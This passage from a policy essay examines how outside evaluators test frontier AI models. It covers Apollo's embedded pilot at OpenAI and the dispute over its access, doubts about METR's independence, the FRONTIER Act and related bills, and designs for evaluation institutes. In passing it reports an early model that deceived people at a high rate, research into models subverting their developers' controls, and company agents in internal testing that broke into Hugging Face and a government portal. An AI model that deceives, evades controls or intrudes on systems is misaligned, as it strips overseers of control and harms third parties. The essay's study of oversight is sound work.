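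It is also uncertain whether the evaluator's advice changed the outcome in the best-known case about a release. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that it deceived people at a high rate, and bluntly advised against deploying that version. Anthropic published the advice in its own report on the model and released a later version, in which it said the problem was largely fixed. But developers routinely keep training a model after an early version, so Anthropic would probably have released a different one anyway.

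The most burdensome changes followed an accident. Cotra writes that by late September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents with misbehaving models. The Hugging Face break-in, which the companies could hardly ignore, contributed, and METR's report on it may have too. The NTSB had the same experience with automatic train control on American railways.

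All these examples are biased towards findings that companies acted on, because companies publicise those findings and an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement may be unable to describe the ones they ignored. Nobody in AI keeps a public record of recommendations and responses, as the American accident boards do, so the share of recommendations that companies adopt can't be calculated.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

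Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (16 November 2026) described a team of six who would spend four months inside OpenAI. They would examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' controls, whether tests can provoke it to try, whether it has tried during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo considered it essential that the agreement give it the right to explain the limits of its work publicly.

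Apollo used that right within three weeks. In early December Alex Meinke, its head of research, said on social media that OpenAI had taken the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Nightingale's view that such narrow access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite result.

According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" that the company had intended to give. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence the company's decision during negotiations. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, told Axios that OpenAI had "leaned into safety".

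Both sides could be describing the same offer. In its November announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI divided Apollo's work into two stages and promised "selected" models, training data and monitoring records for the first. Chen was talking about initial access and Meinke about the full scope. If OpenAI intends to widen the access later, the complaint was premature. If the first stage is the only one, Apollo will be unable to examine three of the four questions it announced, which concern testing, internal use and detection.

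The dispute is useful evidence about how candid reports can be, because Apollo complained publicly about a company whose goodwill it needs. Apollo's contract protected its right to describe the conditions, and it also had a reputation to protect, since a clean report based on a small part of one model's training would have looked foolish later. But Chen's reply suggests that such candour can put an evaluator's access at risk. OpenAI still has to decide how much more Apollo will see, and it now regards Apollo's public statement as a pressure tactic.

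### Critics of evaluation by invitation

Some critics think embedded evaluators are not a check on companies at all. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also thinks METR is not independent by the standards of other professions. Accountants, for example, generally could not audit people they had lived with or dated. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

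Gyges was answering Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison fails on authority, because an AI company can send its evaluators home and a bank cannot do that to its supervisors. Gyges wrote about candour in September, before METR published its autumn reviews, which are harder on Anthropic than a captured evaluator's would be. Social ties may still affect when METR gives Anthropic the benefit of the doubt, and readers of a redacted report could not detect this. METR is also closer to the companies than it would be if it bought its own computing, because they give it free use of their models for its research.

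Mowshowitz is milder, pointing out that no one forced OpenAI to admit anybody and that it chose credible groups, but he also thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's September promise. Transluce agrees that it falls short, writing that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

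A company that has announced its evaluators to the public and to governments has something to lose by dropping them. This gives the evaluators a little security that their contracts do not provide, though less than a statute would. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed a White House accord that commits them to working with independent evaluators, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its pilot as honouring it. But the accord, as Anthropic describes it, is a pledge to partner with evaluators in general, so a company could replace a troublesome evaluator with a more lenient one and still honour it.

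## Design choices for AI evaluation institutes

Companies now write most of the terms on which outsiders test their models, but lawmakers could write them instead. The most detailed U.S. attempt is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license private "independent verification organizations" to assess the largest developers at least every six months. A developer qualifies if, over three years, it has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a critique from the Canary Institute, counts about five such companies. The bill was in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page, and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before new members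 take their seats in January.

Anyone designing an evaluation body has to make six choices, and the bill takes a position on most of them.

### A right of access or an invitation

Under the bill, a developer must give its verifier access to the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for an assessment. Refusing could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day, so a month's refusal would cost up to about $30 million, or 0.3 per cent of the $10 billion that such a company has spent on AI. A company might pay that to keep a damaging document private until after a launch, so the Attorney General's power to ask a court for an order matters more than the fine.

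Access by invitation needs no legislation, and a company that has invited an evaluator may explain what its documents mean, whereas one under a legal duty may send every request through its lawyers. A statute could require a minimum level of access and let companies offer more, though their lawyers would probably advise them not to.

Someone also has to decide what "reasonably necessary" means. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the evaluator record its plan before testing, that the company be allowed to offer alternative evidence, and that a neutral arbitrator make the final decision. It also proposes letting an evaluator conclude that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company could not pass by withholding information. This safeguard works only if the company needs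 a good result, for example to make a sale or get a licence.

An institute's right to obtain evidence must also cover whoever holds that evidence. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside software company for its data and could not give the state's auditors complete answers.

### Protecting what staff say

Employees of AI companies usually have more to fear from their employer than from the police, so keeping their testimony from regulators, as the English safe space does, would not be enough. The law would also have to stop companies from punishing people for talking to evaluators.

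California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does part of this by forbidding large developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Outside evaluators are not among the listed recipients. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access to staff but contains no protection for whistleblowers. The June draft it grew out of did contain such protection, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Attorney General request and read a verifier's supporting materials, which could include interview notes.

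Most protection laws list exceptions. Imminent danger is the easiest to justify, but it can still discourage people from talking. An employee with the same stakes as the engineer in the ferry example would talk only if her risk of punishment were below 4 per cent. Suppose she knows of a flaw that has a 10 per cent chance of counting as an imminent danger, and if it does, her employer has a 50 per cent chance of identifying and punishing her. Her risk is 5 per cent, so she doesn't report the flaw, even though it is the kind the exception was written for.

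An evaluator could pass on a danger reported by an employee without naming her, but her employer might guess who she was. Immunity for people who report promptly, as in American aviation, would work better because she would have much less to lose if her employer identified her. However, someone who caused a danger could escape discipline by reporting it first.

### Deciding what the public reads

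The FRONTIER Act would have the company redact the verifier's report and publish it within 30 days. The company could remove trade secrets, personal information, and details that would endanger its safeguards, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but would have to describe and justify what it removed. The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could challenge a redaction as too broad, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to rule. The verifier could not start that review, although it would have read the whole report and would have no trade secrets of its own in it. It could only refer the matter to the Attorney General as a violation.

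If evaluators decided what to redact, companies could not hide embarrassing findings by calling them trade secrets. But an evaluator may not recognise a detail that a competitor could use, and publication cannot be undone. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full version to the company and the licensing body, and giving the public a statement in a fixed format that covers what the evaluator tested, the result and its limits.

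Rosenbacke and colleagues usefully suggest that information in companies' own records of their decisions be withheld only for a stated reason and a stated period. An expiry date would suit security flaws, which mostly stop being dangerous once they are fixed, better than it would suit training methods.

### Making somebody answer

Under the bill, a company would have 14 days to tell its verifier what it was doing about each recommendation. The verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough, and the company would have to send the opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the report. No company has to do this much in response to either American accident board. But the company would have to publish only the assessment, not its reply, whereas the NTSB posts the Transportation Secretary's replies online.

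The bill does not require the government to respond to verifiers' findings. A verifier could report that the federal minimum requirements for safety frameworks were too weak, and the Under Secretary could ignore the finding without explanation. OSHA's long inaction on combustible dust suggests that regulators need a duty to respond at least as much as companies do. Responding would take some staff time, and the duty would probably produce some formulaic refusals.

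### Appointing, paying and dismissing

The Commerce Secretary would choose the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, and the Under Secretary would have no fixed term. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill appropriates no money for the office. Senator Ed Markey's bill for a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations offers more security. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the president would appoint the board's five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and that no more than three could come from one party. Since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on removals, however, a fixed term may protect a member less than it appears to.

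If an institute only tested and reported, Congress could probably put it in the legislative branch, out of the president's reach, as it has done with the GAO, its audit office. The GAO's head serves for 15 years, and the president cannot dismiss them. Congress could not do the same with a regulator, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), a case about the GAO's head, that Congress cannot give the power to execute the laws to an official whom it can remove. Courts might still object if the institute compelled companies to hand over evidence, and Congress could still cut its budget.

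Private verifiers have a different problem, because each company would hire its own. To counter this, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe, unless the verifier had already identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix.

The threat of losing a licence works better on a verifier with more clients. Suppose a verifier doubts one client's safeguards. If it says so, it has a 30 per cent chance of losing that client. If it keeps quiet, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing its licence and therefore every client.

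| Clients of equal size | Expected loss of business from speaking up | Expected loss from keeping quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 6% | 10% |

With these invented figures, a verifier speaks up only if it has at least four clients, and the top tier has about five companies. Fathom, the main promoter of the verifier model, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers". Competition for five companies would leave most verifiers with one or two clients each. Kalkar and colleagues propose separating payment from evaluation through a common fund, which would give clients less leverage over verifiers.

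The budget also has to cover computing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing, data and model access were at most partially independent.

### Sending findings to an enforcer

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier may refer any breach of the verification rules to the Attorney General. It must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, which broadly means a present or impending risk of one incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary would not have to act but could, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days under a provisional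 order and for 90 days under a final one.

Automatic referral stops an evaluator from withholding bad news to protect a relationship. But it also gives a verifier a reason to write "serious" instead of "imminent" if they know that "imminent" could shut down a client's main product. Kirkham would predict something similar of an ombudsman whose reports were binding.

Giving the enforcer milder measures could reduce that temptation. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, describes a separate House bill that would let regulators limit a model's capabilities or restrict access to it before suspending it or shutting it down. An evaluator would find it easier to report a moderate danger if a moderate response were likely.

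### Three models

Most proposals resemble one of three models. The first is a fact-finding institute separate from the regulator, as the Chemical Safety Board is from OSHA. The second is a single agency with a walled-off investigation branch, as the British government planned for HSSIB until October 2026. The third relies on licensed private verifiers.

| Choice | Institute beside a regulator | One agency with a walled-off branch | Licensed private verifiers |
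|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Needs its own statute, or must wait for invitations | Can share the agency's legal powers | Depends on contracts unless the law obliges companies to open up |
| Staff testimony | Easiest to protect, and easiest for staff to believe in | Protected on paper, but staff may doubt the wall | Needs a law that binds the employer and limits who can read the notes |
| Redactions | Institute can decide, subject to appeal | Agency decides, and may be tempted to hide its own lapses | Company redacts, and the licensing body can review |
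| Duty to respond | Can cover companies and the regulator | Can cover companies, but the agency would be answering itself | Can cover companies; the licensing body needs a separate duty |
| Appointment and money | Can have its own board and budget | Shares the agency's head and budget | Company hires the verifier unless a common fund pays |
| Referral to an enforcer | Can limit it to listed dangers | Hardest to limit, because the enforcers are colleagues | Can limit it to listed dangers, but a referral may cost a client |

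Of the three models, an institute alongside a regulator is the best at getting candid testimony and the only one well placed to criticise the regulator. Its main drawback is that it needs specialists in two places, and Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors. A single agency needs fewer specialists, which was the French government's argument for its nuclear merger, but it has to review its own rules.

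Verifiers could probably grow fastest, because companies would pay for them. King adds in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that licensing them avoids fixing technical standards in law when best practice keeps changing. In aviation, however, the FAA delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and investigators criticised that arrangement after two crashes. Licensed verifiers would at least work for a different company from the one they assess. A legislature could use them for routine assessments and still create a public board to investigate accidents and the verifiers' own mistakes.

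### Where the laws and bills fit

| Law or bill | Closest model | What it does | Biggest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | None: a regulator's reporting law | Makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | No outside evaluator has a right of access |
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | Licensed verifiers | State approves organisations that show expertise and independence | No company has to use one |
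| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Private verifiers, without the licence | Requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 | Names no authority to approve the auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced July 2026 | Licensed verifiers | Gives verifiers access and companies deadlines to reply | No protected testimony; the company hires the verifier |
| Markey's bill, introduced September 2026 | Institute beside a regulator | Creates a board with subpoenas, kept apart from enforcement | Investigates incidents, so routine testing before release is left to others |

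Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies ways to check their claims. They concede that California still needs a stronger evaluation system. SB 813 could supply the evaluators, but it does not require companies to hire them.

According to its sponsors' summary, the FRONTIER Act would override SB 53 and SB 315 by barring states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that if a court struck down the federal duties, the ban on state rules could survive. That would leave companies with fewer obligations than they have now.

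Two other proposals would create boards. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner, would put an AI Risk Board inside the federal standards institute. Agency heads would pick its members, who might then have to criticise those agencies. In November a bipartisan group proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A board of that kind belongs with the institute model. The old Cyber Safety Review Board produced a harsh report on Microsoft in 2024, but it had no subpoena power and no basis in statute. A successor would need subpoena power to hold a less cooperative company to account and a statute to outlast a hostile administration.

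The most modest proposal requires almost no powers. As a first step, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask every AI company to say publicly who inside it can stop a system, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. An answer counts only if it includes a named person, a date, a number others can measure, and either a stop that somebody has used or tested or an admission that nobody has. A body could have the sole job of publishing which companies had answered. This would cost little and threaten nobody's job, but publication does not always get a reply. The Chemical Safety Board already publishes which companies have not answered, and Yenkin-Majestic still has not replied.

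The next Congress may reopen all these choices. Johnson (2026) reported on 2 December, in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complain that the government is not enforcing existing laws.

### Where the comparison with accident boards fails

An accident board investigates something that everyone agrees has happened. An institute that tests a model before release has to predict what could go wrong, and a company can dispute a prediction for much longer than it can dispute that an accident happened. However, an evaluator can run the same model repeatedly if the company keeps a copy, while an accident board can't repeat a crash. The kill switch bill would require companies to preserve operating records and model weights, the numbers that define a model. With that evidence,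 investigators would need staff more to say what managers knew and decided than to explain what the model did.

AI accidents also happen before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were in internal training and testing. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. In June, OpenAI's agents also breached a statistics portal that an Australian government agency used. The company learned of the breach in August, and Australia's prime minister said OpenAI did not notify him until 10 September, when it emailed a general government inbox. An accident board would already have had incidents to investigate, and Markey's board would also cover near misses.

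The small number of AI companies makes candour harder in some ways. An evaluator that works by invitation could lose a fifth of its subjects by offending one of five companies. Accident boards also deal with the same firms repeatedly, and the NTSB has investigated Boeing's aircraft for decades without becoming timid, but Boeing cannot keep the board away from a crash. Sources are also easier to guess when safety teams are small. One advantage of repeated visits is that an evaluator who returns every six months can see whether the company kept its last promise.

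Secrecy is a harder problem. American law stops the NTSB from releasing cockpit sound recordings, but the board publishes transcripts, so readers lose little. An AI evaluator may have to withhold the evidence, such as the instructions that led a model to help design a weapon. A second evaluator could repeat the test in private and publish whether it got the same result. This would give readers a second opinion without revealing the instructions, though the field is so small that the two evaluators may be friends.

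Time may be the most serious difference. The NTSB could wait half a century for automatic train control because Congress could still order it after that wait. Suppose a verifier under the FRONTIER Act reports a serious but not imminently catastrophic flaw five days before a release. The company's reply is due 14 days after the report, the verifier's opinion within 21 days and publication within 30. By day 30, the public has been using the model for 25 days, and if the company has released the weights, nobody can recall them.

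A legislature could give an evaluator power to block a model's release, but the evaluator would then be a regulator and would have reasons to defend its earlier approvals. A narrower law could require the company to publish its reply to the evaluator's report before releasing the model. The evaluator would still have no enforcement power, because it could not extend the wait or refuse permission, but a regulator would have to punish companies that released a model without publishing a reply. A company could reply in one line and release the model the next day, but it would have refused in writing to fix the flaw before anyone was exposed to it. A company racing a rival would resent even a few days' delay, and if it chose its own evaluator, it would have a reason to pick one whose reports were easy to answer.
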